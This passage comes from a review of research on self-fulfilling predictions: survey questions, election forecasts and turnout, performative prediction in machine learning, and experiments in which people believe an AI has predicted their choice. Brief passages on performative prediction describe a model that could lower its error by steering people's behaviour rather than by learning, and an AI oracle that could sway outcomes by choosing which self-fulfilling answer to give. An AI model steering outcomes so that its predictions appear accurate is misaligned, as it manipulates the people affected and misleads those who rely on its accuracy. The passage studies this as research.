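| Wilding and colleagues | The same tests, adjusted for publication bias | 0.08 |
| Wilding and colleagues | The 27 tests with a low risk of bias | 0.07 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised trials on health behaviour | 0.09 |

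If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises that share to about 61%, and an effect of 0.1 raises it to between 54% and 55%. Rodrigues and colleagues think even 0.09 may be too high, because they found signs of publication bias and because some trials did more than ask questions.

Part of the drop from 0.24 to 0.14 occurred because Wilding and colleagues also counted questions about past behaviour and satisfaction, which is unrelated to bias. Questions about past behaviour had an average effect of only 0.07, while questions that asked people to predict their own behaviour still averaged 0.25. But that 0.25 includes studies with an unclear or high risk of bias, which across all types of question averaged 0.20, nearly three times as much as low-risk studies. The true effect of a self-prediction is therefore probably well below 0.25, though it may be somewhat above 0.1.

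Seven of the studies show how counting only the people who answered the questions can bias the result. Comparing the control group with everyone who was supposed to answer gave an average effect of 0.08, while comparing it only with those who did answer gave 0.42. People who fill in a questionnaire about cancer screening are probably keener on screening to begin with, so the second figure partly reflects that existing interest. The first figure is a little too low as an estimate of the effect of answering, because it includes people who never saw the questions, but it is the right one for estimating the effect of sending out a questionnaire.

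Nobody knows why the questions work when they do. They might bring people's attitudes to mind, make the behaviour easier to imagine, or make people uncomfortable if they don't live up to their answers. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations, but one study of bowel cancer screening fits the discomfort explanation best. Among people who received a questionnaire about screening, 97.8% later returned their test kit, compared with 94.5% of the control group and 94.3% of those whose questionnaire came with a £5 reward. The reward may have given people a reason to answer other than believing in screening, so they felt less need to live up to their answers.

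The effect also depends on the behaviour and fades with time. It was largest for flossing (0.61, from three tests) and absent for drinking alcohol. Among the trials with a 12-month follow-up that Rodrigues and colleagues found, only one, with 6,835 people, still showed an effect (0.08). In one early success, a small experiment before the 1984 presidential election, students were more likely to vote if someone had asked them to predict whether they would. But across eight tests of voting, Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.06, not distinguishable from zero.

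## Public forecasts: election odds and the voters who read them

Before a big election, millions of voters read predictions of who will win. Some forecasts give a candidate's expected share of the vote, and others give her chance of winning. These numbers can look very different even when they come from the same polls. If polls put a candidate on 52% in a two-way race, with a margin of error of four points, she has about an 84% chance of winning. A supporter who reads "84%" may decide to stay at home, when "52%" might have made them think that every vote counts.

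Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) examined whether forecasts like these could keep people from voting.

### What readers take from the two kinds of forecast

They first described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 Americans. Candidate A shared the reader's views and was well qualified, while candidate B was less qualified and did not share them. One group read A's projected vote share, which ranged from 45% to 55%. Another read the matching chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and a third read both. The table gives people's average answers when A was furthest ahead.

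| Forecast people read | Vote share they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw one number were poor at working out the other. Those who saw the vote share put A's chance of winning far too low, and those who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide. Some people mixed the two up. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. People who saw the chance of winning were also more certain about who would win, by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference was larger when A was ahead.

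The two forecasts were not exactly equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a two-point margin of error, and with a margin that small, a candidate on 55% would be almost certain to win. This probably matters little, because seeing the margin of error made no difference to people's answers.

About 93% of people in every group said they would vote in such an election, so the survey could hardly have detected an effect on turnout. People can say they will vote without giving anything up, so in the second experiment Westwood and colleagues charged participants to vote.

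### A game in which voting costs a dollar

In this experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of an online game, starting with $15 each. Each round, the researchers randomly assigned every player to one of two teams. Players could pay $1 to vote for their team, which supposedly made it more likely to win. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's forecast share of the vote, between 40% and 60%, and its chance of winning, between 1% and 90%. They believed these numbers came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had drawn them at random.

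Players voted less often when the chance of winning was further from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

Westwood and colleagues conclude that chances of winning discourage voters far more than vote shares do. In their estimates, voting fell by about 0.17 percentage points for each point that the chance of winning was away from 50, and by about 0.13 for each point that the vote share was. The second figure is very imprecise, because all the vote shares were within ten points of 50. The estimates also allow a simpler reading, that players reacted to both numbers in much the same way and a chance of winning discourages more people mainly because it is usually further from 50.

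Players seem to have used the forecast to judge roughly whether either side could still win, rather than calculating whether a vote was worth its price. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a $1 vote paid off only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the result. That chance shrinks as the group grows, yet in a follow-up experiment players behaved the same whether they heard that their group had about 30 members or about 500.

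### From the game to real elections

Gelman, who also disputed the bruise study, agrees that stating a candidate's chance of winning makes readers overestimate the lead. But Gelman is much less sure that it changes turnout, because small interventions rarely have large effects on behaviour and many other things influence whether people vote. Gelman notes, however, that a small effect would be enough to change the result of a close election.

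The game left out most of those other influences. Players had no sense of civic duty, no friends who would ask whether they had voted, and no party worker at the door. They also decided with the forecast in front of them, whereas a voter may have read one days earlier. These differences suggest that the effect on real turnout is smaller than in the game, though nobody knows by how much.

Lower turnout would also not necessarily change who wins. In the game, lopsided forecasts discouraged players on both the leading and trailing teams. To affect the result, forecasts have to reach more supporters of one side than the other. Westwood and colleagues argue that this happened in 2016, because the forecasting websites had mostly left-leaning audiences.

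Suppose that a fifth of eligible voters follow the forecasts, that two thirds of these followers support the favourite, and that a forecast of 90% lowers turnout among all of them by 6.9 points, as it did in the game. If about 60% of the electorate votes, the favourite's lead shrinks by about 0.8 points. Clinton lost Wisconsin by 0.8 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Michigan by 0.2, so this effect could have mattered in all three. If the real effect is a quarter as large, the lead shrinks by only 0.2 points, which could have mattered only in Michigan. We can't tell from the game which figure is closer to the truth.

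Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. But exit polls leave almost no doubt about the result, unlike forecasts. In American field experiments, phoning people to tell them about polls showing a close race raised turnout among those reached. Sending postcards about how close the race was had no effect, perhaps because many people didn't read them.

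An accident in 2018 gives clearer evidence that a forecast can influence people, though these were traders, not voters. On the night of the elections to the US House of Representatives, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of taking the House. The odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose slightly. Because the forecast was a mistake, the traders were probably reacting to the forecast itself. It is usually much harder to tell whether people are reacting to a forecast or to other information. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which treats betting prices as public forecasts, points out that donors and journalists see polls, debates and prices at the same time, so nobody has yet isolated the effect of the prices.

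### Real forecasts in the 2022 midterms

In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues studied how people reacted to real forecasts during the 2022 American midterm elections. They recruited 1,327 people and built a website that forecast the elections for governor. Before election day, 1,020 of them visited the site and saw the forecast for their own state in one of four graphic designs. After the election, 884 returned to see the forecast next to the result.

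Seeing a forecast changed people's emotions by fractions of a point on a seven-point scale. When a Democrat was the favourite, for example, positive emotions rose by 0.35 points and negative ones fell by 0.30. The forecast's design also affected how likely people said they were to vote. When a Republican was the favourite, this rating was 0.78 points higher among people who saw two shaded bars, one for each candidate's likely share of the vote, than among people who saw a single plot of dots.

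However, the study cannot show whether forecasts make people more or less likely to vote, because Yang and colleagues did not ask about voting intentions before people saw a forecast and had no comparison group that saw none. Their sample was also unusually active in politics. Of those who returned, 77% said they had voted, compared with 46% of the general public.

People's written comments suggest why an average effect is hard to find. About 9% said that seeing their own candidate ahead might discourage voting, while 7% said it might encourage voting. If their candidate was behind, 6% thought this might discourage voting and 9% thought it might encourage it. Nearly a third said that they would vote regardless or that other things would decide whether they voted. Forecasts may also shift votes towards the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Lammers,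 Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong either effect is.

The clearest change was in trust. After the election, people whose forecast had named the right winner rated its accuracy, fairness and reliability 0.82 points higher than before. In Nevada, the only one of the 15 states where the forecast named the wrong winner, trust was an estimated 0.28 points lower than it would have been after a correct forecast. Forecasters therefore gain authority by being right. Like Merton's prophet, they could gain it even from a forecast that had helped bring about the result.

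### Forecasts that stay right after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so make it wrong. Two papers answered him in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, which was about prices, and one by Herbert Simon about elections. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, gives a simple version of the 1954 papers' reasoning.

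Call the share of the vote that a forecaster announces *p*, and the share that the candidate then receives *f*(*p*). The forecast is right only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Suppose there is a mild bandwagon effect, so that every ten points in the announced share add three points to the result:

$$f(p) = 0.40 + 0.3p$$

Suppose also that the candidate would get 52% if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster who knows this and announces 52% will be wrong, because the announcement itself raises the result to 55.6%. Announcing 55.6% raises it to 56.7%, which is closer but still wrong. To find the forecast that stays right, we set the result equal to the announcement:

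$$p = 0.40 + 0.3p \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.7p = 0.40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.571$$

If the forecaster announces 57.1%, the candidate gets 57.1%. The forecast is perfectly accurate, and it has added five points to her vote.

Such a point also exists for other reactions, as long as *f* has no jumps. In a square graph of *f*, with the announced share along the bottom and the result up the side, the forecast is right wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Shares must lie between 0% and 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, even if it slopes downwards, as it does for underdog effects.

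The argument fails if the curve jumps. For example, if all voters support a candidate when the forecast puts her below 50% and desert her when it puts her at 50% or more, any announced forecast will be wrong.

Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it in practice. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters only half believe it, the curve changes, and so does the correct forecast. The existence result also does not always hold beyond simple examples. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) showed that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

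### When several forecasts would come true

A curve can also meet the diagonal more than once. Suppose that a fifth of voters will support an independent candidate regardless of the forecast and two fifths never will. The remaining two fifths like her but do not want to waste their vote. Some of them will vote for her if the forecast puts her at 30%, others only if it puts her at 40%, and by 50% all of them will. The curve is then roughly S-shaped. It starts flat at 20%, climbs steeply, and flattens out again at 60%.

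| Announced share | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| **20%** | **20%** |
| 35% | 30% |
| **40%** | **40%** |
| 45% | 50% |
| **60%** | **60%** |
| 80% | 60% |

Forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60% would each come true, but the 40% forecast is unstable. If the forecaster announces 41%, the candidate gets 42%, and if each new forecast repeats the last result, her share climbs through 44%, 48% and 56% to 60%. Starting from 39%, it falls to 20%. The 20% and 60% forecasts are stable because small errors shrink with each new forecast.

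Suppose a candidate in a two-way race would get 20% of the vote if a forecaster predicted 20%, and 60% if the forecaster predicted 60%. Either forecast would be exactly right, but the first would make her lose and the second would make her win. Comparing the forecast with the result could not reveal that the forecast had decided the election. The forecaster need not have intended this, because someone who cares only about accuracy still has to choose one of the two forecasts, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

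*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes the same point about an AI system that only answers questions. A founder asks it how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate once announced, the system affects her company's chances by choosing which one to report. Heitzig proposes that the system report a range, fixed in advance by a mathematical rule that leaves it no choice. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without a forecast to the fixed point reached by repeated correction. In the bandwagon example above, that would be 52% to 57%.

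An election can have several correct forecasts only if people react strongly to them. If two different forecasts of a party's share would each come true when announced, the result must rise by as much as the forecast does between them, so somewhere in that range a one-point rise in the forecast must raise the result by at least a point. The election experiments found much weaker reactions. In the game, one more point in a team's chance of winning changed turnout by less than a fifth of a point, for leading and trailing teams alike. An ordinary race between two established parties therefore probably has only one correct forecast, close to what would have happened without it.

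People are more likely to react strongly to a forecast when they want to do what everyone else does, as in Merton's bank run. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", and calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits". If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be right even when the same forecaster could not have predicted the outcome in private.

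*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the chance of an event depends on people's average belief about it through an S-shaped curve, and people revise their beliefs after seeing what happens. The average belief can appear to settle at one fixed point, but occasionally it switches suddenly to another. These switches become much rarer as people give more weight to the distant past, though they never stop entirely. A long run of accurate forecasts is therefore poor evidence, in such a world, that the next one will be accurate.

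### Prediction models that change their own data

An election forecaster publishes one number for everyone, whereas a bank's credit model scores each applicant separately, and the bank updates it as new data come in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the fixed-point argument to models like the bank's. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

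In their notation, θ stands for the settings of a model and *D*(θ) for the data that result when someone puts that model to use. A loss function ℓ measures the model's error on each case *Z*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D* stays the same whichever model is in use. Without that assumption, there are two different things that "the best model" could mean:

$$\text{stable:}\quad \theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{optimal:}\quad \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

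A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller average error on the data that this model brought about, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if its average error on the data it brings about is smaller than any other model's would be on the data that the other model would bring about. Current data are enough to check for stability but not for optimality, because they do not show how people would have behaved under a different model.

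Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics fits a lender with two equally large groups of borrowers. If the lender gives everyone a risk score of 50%, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second default. Higher scores mean higher interest, so each ten-point change in a score moves the default rate two percentage points in the same direction. The table shows the riskier group (the safer group is its mirror image).

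| Score given to the riskier group | Share who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

A lender who retrains the model on each new set of results raises the riskier group's score from 50% to 70%, then to 74% and 74.8%, and settles at 75%, where the score matches the default rate. But the model with the smallest error gives the group a score of 83%, although only 77% then default. Exaggerating the risk reduces the error because harsher scores push more of the group into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A system trained purely to reduce its error could improve by either learning or steering.

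### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ and β describe the loss function. A large γ means error rises steeply as the settings move away from their best values, and a small β means the slope of the error changes only gradually when the data or the settings change. Each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

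With squared error and a single number to predict, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the bandwagon example ε is 0.3, and each corrected forecast is 0.3 times as far from 57.1% as the one before. The S-shaped curve has a slope of 2 in its steep part, so it fails the condition, and it has three stable forecasts instead of one. In the example where voters desert any candidate forecast to get 50% or more, retraining alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% forever.

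Under similar conditions, a weak reaction also keeps the stable and the optimal model close together. Without such a guarantee, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the only stable model has the largest error of any model, when each is measured on the data it produces. The mathematics doesn't determine how large ε is for real people. Perdomo and colleagues tested their method on real credit data but simulated the borrowers' reactions.

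### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many real decisions break the condition because they depend on a cut-off. A lender that rejects everyone with a score above 60% treats an applicant at 59.9% very differently from one at 60.1%, so a tiny change in the model can greatly change what happens to people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, although most earlier convergence results assume there are none.

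Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are possible even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, and that an algorithm can find them efficiently. Accuracy here means that predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and within the groups covered by a chosen set of tests. The predictor achieves this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Suppose again that voters desert any candidate forecast to get 50% or more. If a forecaster tosses a coin to decide between announcing 49% and 51%, the candidate will win every vote half the time and none the other half. Over many elections, the average forecast and the average result are both 50%.

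As this example suggests, such forecasts can be accurate but nearly useless. Perdomo showed that predictions can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the differences between outcomes. For example, pupils might pass half the time if their teacher gives them a 50% chance, but always pass if the teacher says they certainly will. Both predictions are accurate, but the 50% prediction doesn't help identify who will pass, and half of the pupils fail when the teacher makes it.

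Testing a system on its existing users can also be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model's results carry over from a sample, such as those users, to everyone who might use the system. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it from the results.

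Sometimes a forecaster can avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast exists, even for self-defeating predictions, if it is conditional on something observable that separates the forecast from the outcome. Suppose that an election forecast affects the result only by changing how many people from each party vote. The forecaster can then publish the expected result for each combination of party turnouts. Readers may still stay at home, but that changes which expected result applies without making any of them wrong.

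## An AI said to have predicted your choice: the two-box experiments

People may react to a prediction even if they haven't seen it, as long as they believe someone has made one. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, tested this in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. The researchers told people that an AI had predicted their choice but kept the prediction hidden, and many of these people then gave up a dollar they could simply have taken.

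### Newcomb's problem for a dollar

The task is a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and first discussed in print by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI predicts the choice beforehand. If it predicts that the participant will take only Box B, that box gets $3, and if it predicts that the participant will take both, Box B stays empty. Nothing the participant does after the prediction can change the contents.

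| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both | $4 | $1 |

A causal reasoner decides by comparing what each choice would bring about. The prediction is already made, so the participant's choice cannot change which column of the table applies. In each column, taking both boxes pays a dollar more, so a causal reasoner takes both, however good the AI is at predicting.

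Evidential reasoning asks what each choice would indicate. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, and people who take both usually find it empty. Let *q* be the probability that the prediction matches the choice, whichever choice that is. The average payoffs are then:

$$\text{only Box B: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1 + 3(1-q) = 4 - 3q$$

The two expected payoffs are equal when 3*q* = 4 − 3*q*, so *q* = 2/3. An evidential reasoner takes only Box B if they think the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, and both boxes if they think it is right less often.

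In the usual version of the puzzle, one box holds $1,000 and the other may hold $1 million. The statistician Radford Neal calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that evidential reasoning favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Philosophers have not settled which kind of reasoning is correct. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking both.

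Neal argues for taking both boxes, at least against any predictor that could exist today. A near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. She could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, so her choice might determine whether the box is filled. A fairly accurate predictor does not need to simulate anyone. Suppose that 80% of people are in a group where 5% take only one box, and 20% are in a group where 55% do. A predictor who knows only each person's group can be right 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

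That would be accurate enough for evidential reasoning to favour taking only Box B in Naito and Shirado's task. But the argument fails for a participant who knows her own group and how the predictor treats it, because she can already work out how likely Box B is to be full, and her choice gives her no further evidence. The argument works only if the predictor's accuracy still applies to her once she has accounted for everything else she knows.

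Skipping lunch made sense for the dinner guest whose host would have expected him to be hungry, if the food was there, but leaving Box A behind costs a participant a dollar whether or not Box B is full.

### How many people left the dollar

Naito and Shirado first tested 200 people. Half saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their mouse cursor, and read that an AI would predict their choice. The other half saw a picker wheel, which decided the contents of Box B at random. In the AI group, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel group (*p* = 0.025).

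The second study divided 601 people among four groups. After choosing, but before seeing what was in Box B, they estimated how often the AI or the random generator would match their choice if they played 100 times.

| Group | Took only Box B | Average estimate of matches |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no interaction | 45.0% | 62.1% |
| AI, after a chat | 42.0% | 62.9% |
| Random generator, no interaction | 15.3% | 50.4% |
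| Random generator, after ten trial draws | 15.3% | 49.7% |

The chat was meant to make the AI seem perceptive. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked people about their last expensive purchase, then about luck, risk and regret. After eight exchanges it described their personality and told them it knew what they would do next, without naming the choice. Its instructions were to make them feel "Understood" and "Predicted". The chat had no detectable effect on their choices or on how accurate they thought the AI was. With about 150 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the word "AI" was evidently enough to produce most of the difference.

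Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that an AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Pooling assumes that both studies estimate the same effect, which is doubtful. The odds ratio was about 2.0 in the first study and 4.3 in the second, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The AI groups behaved almost identically in both studies, and the gap arose mainly because 26% of people took only Box B when a wheel filled the box, but only 15.3% did when a random generator filled it.

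Neither causal nor evidential reasoning gives anyone a reason to leave a dollar behind when chance has filled the other box. Some people who left it may have misread the task, paid little attention or suspected a trick. Their number depended on how the researchers presented chance, so it is safer to say that an AI prediction led 15 to 28 more people in every 100 to leave the dollar. Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority, but this figure includes people who would have left the dollar anyway.

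They also report that leaving the dollar reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Both figures describe the same average loss of about 43 cents per person, since 42.9% of people in the AI groups across the two studies gave up $1. That loss is 10.7% of the $4 each person could have had if Box B was full, and 42.9% of the $1 if it was empty.

### Job offers, data plans and freelance work

In the third study, 303 people read three stories with the same structure as the boxes. In one, a job candidate has interviewed at a company that makes offers only to people it predicts will not pursue interviews elsewhere. The company has already made its final decision when a second, equally attractive company invites the candidate to an interview. Declining corresponds to leaving the dollar. In another story, a customer can take free mobile data, but their provider reserves a discount for people it predicts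 will use little. In the last, a freelancer can apply for both a low-paid task and a high-paid one, on a site that gives priority for the high-paid task to people it predicts will apply for nothing else.

Each participant read one story with an AI predictor, one with human experts and one with no prediction. They chose the restrained option in 26.7% of the AI stories, 36.6% of the human-expert stories and 10.6% of the stories without a prediction. The difference between the human experts and the AI was statistically significant (odds ratio 1.67, *p* = 0.032). People therefore react this way to human predictors as well as to machines, and here they gave the human experts somewhat more predictive authority than the AI.

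These choices were hypothetical, and participants received the same payment whatever they chose. The stories also offer ordinary reasons for restraint. A candidate might worry that the company will hear about the other interview, and a customer might want to look like a light user when the provider next reviews its plans. In the versions without a prediction, the job and mobile data stories don't mention that the company or the provider prefers restraint, so part of the rise from 10.6% may come from learning about that preference. This does not affect the comparison between the AI and the human experts, because participants learned about the same preference in both cases.

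### Five rounds with a fixed prediction

The fourth study had 201 people play the box game five times. After each round, they saw the AI's prediction and what they had earned. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for one group, so Box B was always full, and always predicted "both" for the other group, so Box B was always empty. Nobody told the participants that the predictions were fixed.

In the group with the empty box, the share of people who took only Box B fell from just over half in the first round to about 31% in the last. The AI's apparent accuracy therefore rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, although it had learned nothing. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling dynamic, and it fits Merton's definition because the prediction left the box empty, which led more people to behave as predicted.

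But people could have behaved this way without believing in the AI's foresight. Those who took only Box B earned nothing, while Box A would have given them a dollar. They would have learned the same lesson if Box B had been empty for some other reason. The other group is more informative, because people there saw round after round that the AI had predicted "only Box B". If they had felt drawn towards the prediction, more of them should have begun to take only that box, but the share stayed about the same. People who took both boxes were earning $4 a round and would have lost some of that by switching, so this is evidence against a strong pull but not against a weak one.

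Naito and Shirado put more weight on the 31% who still took only Box B in the last round, after it had been empty four times. This was twice the share in the random groups of the second study, and these people still rated the AI's accuracy above chance. However, the random groups had played only once, so a fair comparison would need people who had seen a random device leave the box empty four times in a row. Some of them might also have bet that it was due to be full.

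### Why did they leave it?

Naito and Shirado's explanation, which they call predictive binding, is that people believe the AI has foreseen what they expect to do and treat their actual choice as bound to that expectation. The paper calls this second belief internal coherence. Someone who holds both beliefs strongly sees only two possible outcomes: taking one box and finding it full, or taking both and finding Box B empty.

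Belief in the AI's accuracy cannot explain the choices by itself. The average estimate was about 62%, below the two thirds at which evidential reasoning starts to favour one box. At 62%, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. Some people must have given estimates above two thirds, and if evidential reasoning drove the choices, most of them should have taken only Box B. Yet the estimates of people who took one box and people who took both did not differ significantly in either AI group (*p* = 0.08 without the chat and 0.63 with it). People gave their estimates after choosing, so those who left the dollar could have rated the AI more highly to justify their choice. The similar estimates suggest that many of them had not weighed the AI's accuracy against the money.

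Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, while Neal thought that many people would still take one. Neal seems to have been right about how people behave, since over 40% of participants took one box when they believed the predictor was about 62% accurate, even though the payoffs favoured one box much less than Nozick's did.

Naito and Shirado conclude that internal coherence must explain what belief in accuracy does not. They estimated it indirectly, by fitting a mathematical model to the choices in the second study. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups. The model gave an 82.6% probability that internal coherence was higher in the AI groups, which they accept is not decisive.

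The predictive binding model's fit is weaker support than it first appears. On the paper's main measure, where lower is better, the model scores 713, compared with 729 for a model in which people see no link between their choice and the prediction. But that simpler model has to assume the same rate of one-box choices in every group. Assuming one rate for the AI groups and another for the random groups, with no psychological explanation, would give a score of about 670, and so would describe the difference between AI and chance better than the predictive binding model does.

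Another possible explanation, which Shafir and Tversky (1992) argued for in *Thinking through uncertainty*, is that people often fail to consider each possibility separately when they do not know which one holds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by competing, whatever the other does. Many of their participants competed when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. Shafir and Tversky interpreted Newcomb's problem the same way. A person who imagined Box B full, and then imagined it empty, would see that taking both boxes was better in either case.

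Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a version of the boxes, with 20 points in the first and possibly 250 in the second. They told participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice, and that 92% of those who took only the second box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. The program did not exist, but 65% took only the second box. This is a higher share than in Naito and Shirado's studies, which fits the idea that evidential reasoning plays some part, because the prize was relatively larger and the claimed accuracy much higher. But the comparison is rough, because the study had only 40 people and a different setting. Neal objects that the stakes were around a dollar and that people probably spent little time thinking, and both objections also apply to the newer studies.

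Failing to think through each case cannot fully explain the results, because people in the random groups also did not know what was in Box B, and most of them took both boxes. Shafir and Tversky discuss quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing that they can. That fits the AI groups better, because people's choices might seem to influence a prediction but not a wheel.

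A more mundane possibility is that participants didn't trust that the contents of the box were already fixed. Online participants can't watch a box being filled, and a computer could easily decide its contents after they click. Anyone who suspected this would have a causal reason to take only Box B when an AI was involved, but not when a wheel was. Shafir and Tversky tried to guard against this suspicion by having participants tell the experimenter their preference before pressing a key to see the result. Naito and Shirado told participants that the contents were fixed and checked that they understood the task, but participants could have understood this without believing it.

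The AI groups differed from the random groups in three ways at once, because they had an AI, a prediction and some reason to expect the prediction to be accurate. An AI that filled the box without predicting anything would be a useful additional comparison. The result for human experts suggests that the prediction matters more than the AI.

No AI predicted anything in these studies, so they test what people believe about AI without its actual accuracy affecting the results. In the first study, the software always "predicted" that people would take only Box B, so everyone found $3 there and those who took both boxes left with $4. Naito and Shirado expect that a system with a proven record would have a stronger effect, which is plausible but untested here. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more likely to take only Box B (*p* = 0.011), and Naito and Shirado take this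 as a sign that ignorance of AI did not cause that choice. But the questionnaire asked people to rate themselves, so it may have measured confidence with AI more than knowledge of it.

### An advisor who states the forecast

An AI advisor usually tells people what it predicts. For example, a student who asks whether to take an evening course might hear that she will probably drop out by March. An important difference in the box experiments is that participants learned the prediction only after they had chosen.

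If the AI had announced its prediction first, a participant who heard "only Box B" would know that the box held $3 and could take both boxes for $4. One who heard "both" would know that Box B was empty and would take both to get the remaining dollar. Anyone who wanted the money would take both boxes in either case, so "both" is the only announcement that could come true. The reason for leaving the dollar therefore depends on not knowing the prediction. Neal notes that advocates of causal and evidential reasoning widely agree on taking both boxes when the contents are visible.

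Payment matters just as much. Participants earned up to $3 more if the AI had predicted they would leave the dollar, so an evidential reasoner had a financial reason to leave it. The student is not paid for dropping out, so evidential reasoning gives her no reason to make the prediction come true, though the forecast may still discourage her or lead her to study less. The increase in people who left the dollar, 15 to 28 in every 100, is therefore not an estimate of how many would follow an advisor's stated forecast.

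The experiments are closer to cases where an employer, insurer or lender acts on a prediction that people cannot see. Even then, people often have good reason to behave as the predictor would like, because their behaviour can affect later decisions. For example, a driver who brakes gently because her insurer monitors her may get a lower premium next year. Naito and Shirado's results suggest that some people would give up a possible benefit even when the decision was already final, as in the scenario where candidates turned down an interview that might have got them a job. An AI advisor could lead users to do the same if they believed that it also passed its predictions to employers or lenders. For advisors that talk only to the user, experiments in which people see an AI's score of themselves are a better guide.

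## AI scores shown to the people they describe, and AI help that was not there

In the box experiments, people learned the AI's prediction only after they had chosen. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied people who knew about a prediction before they acted. The prediction was how much money they would return to a stranger who had trusted them with it.

### Borrowers and their predicted repayments

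An investor starts with 10 units of money, each worth ten cents, and can keep them all or give them all to a borrower. If the investor gives them to the borrower, they triple to 30, and the borrower can return any number of them, including none. The investor gains only if the borrower returns more than 10.

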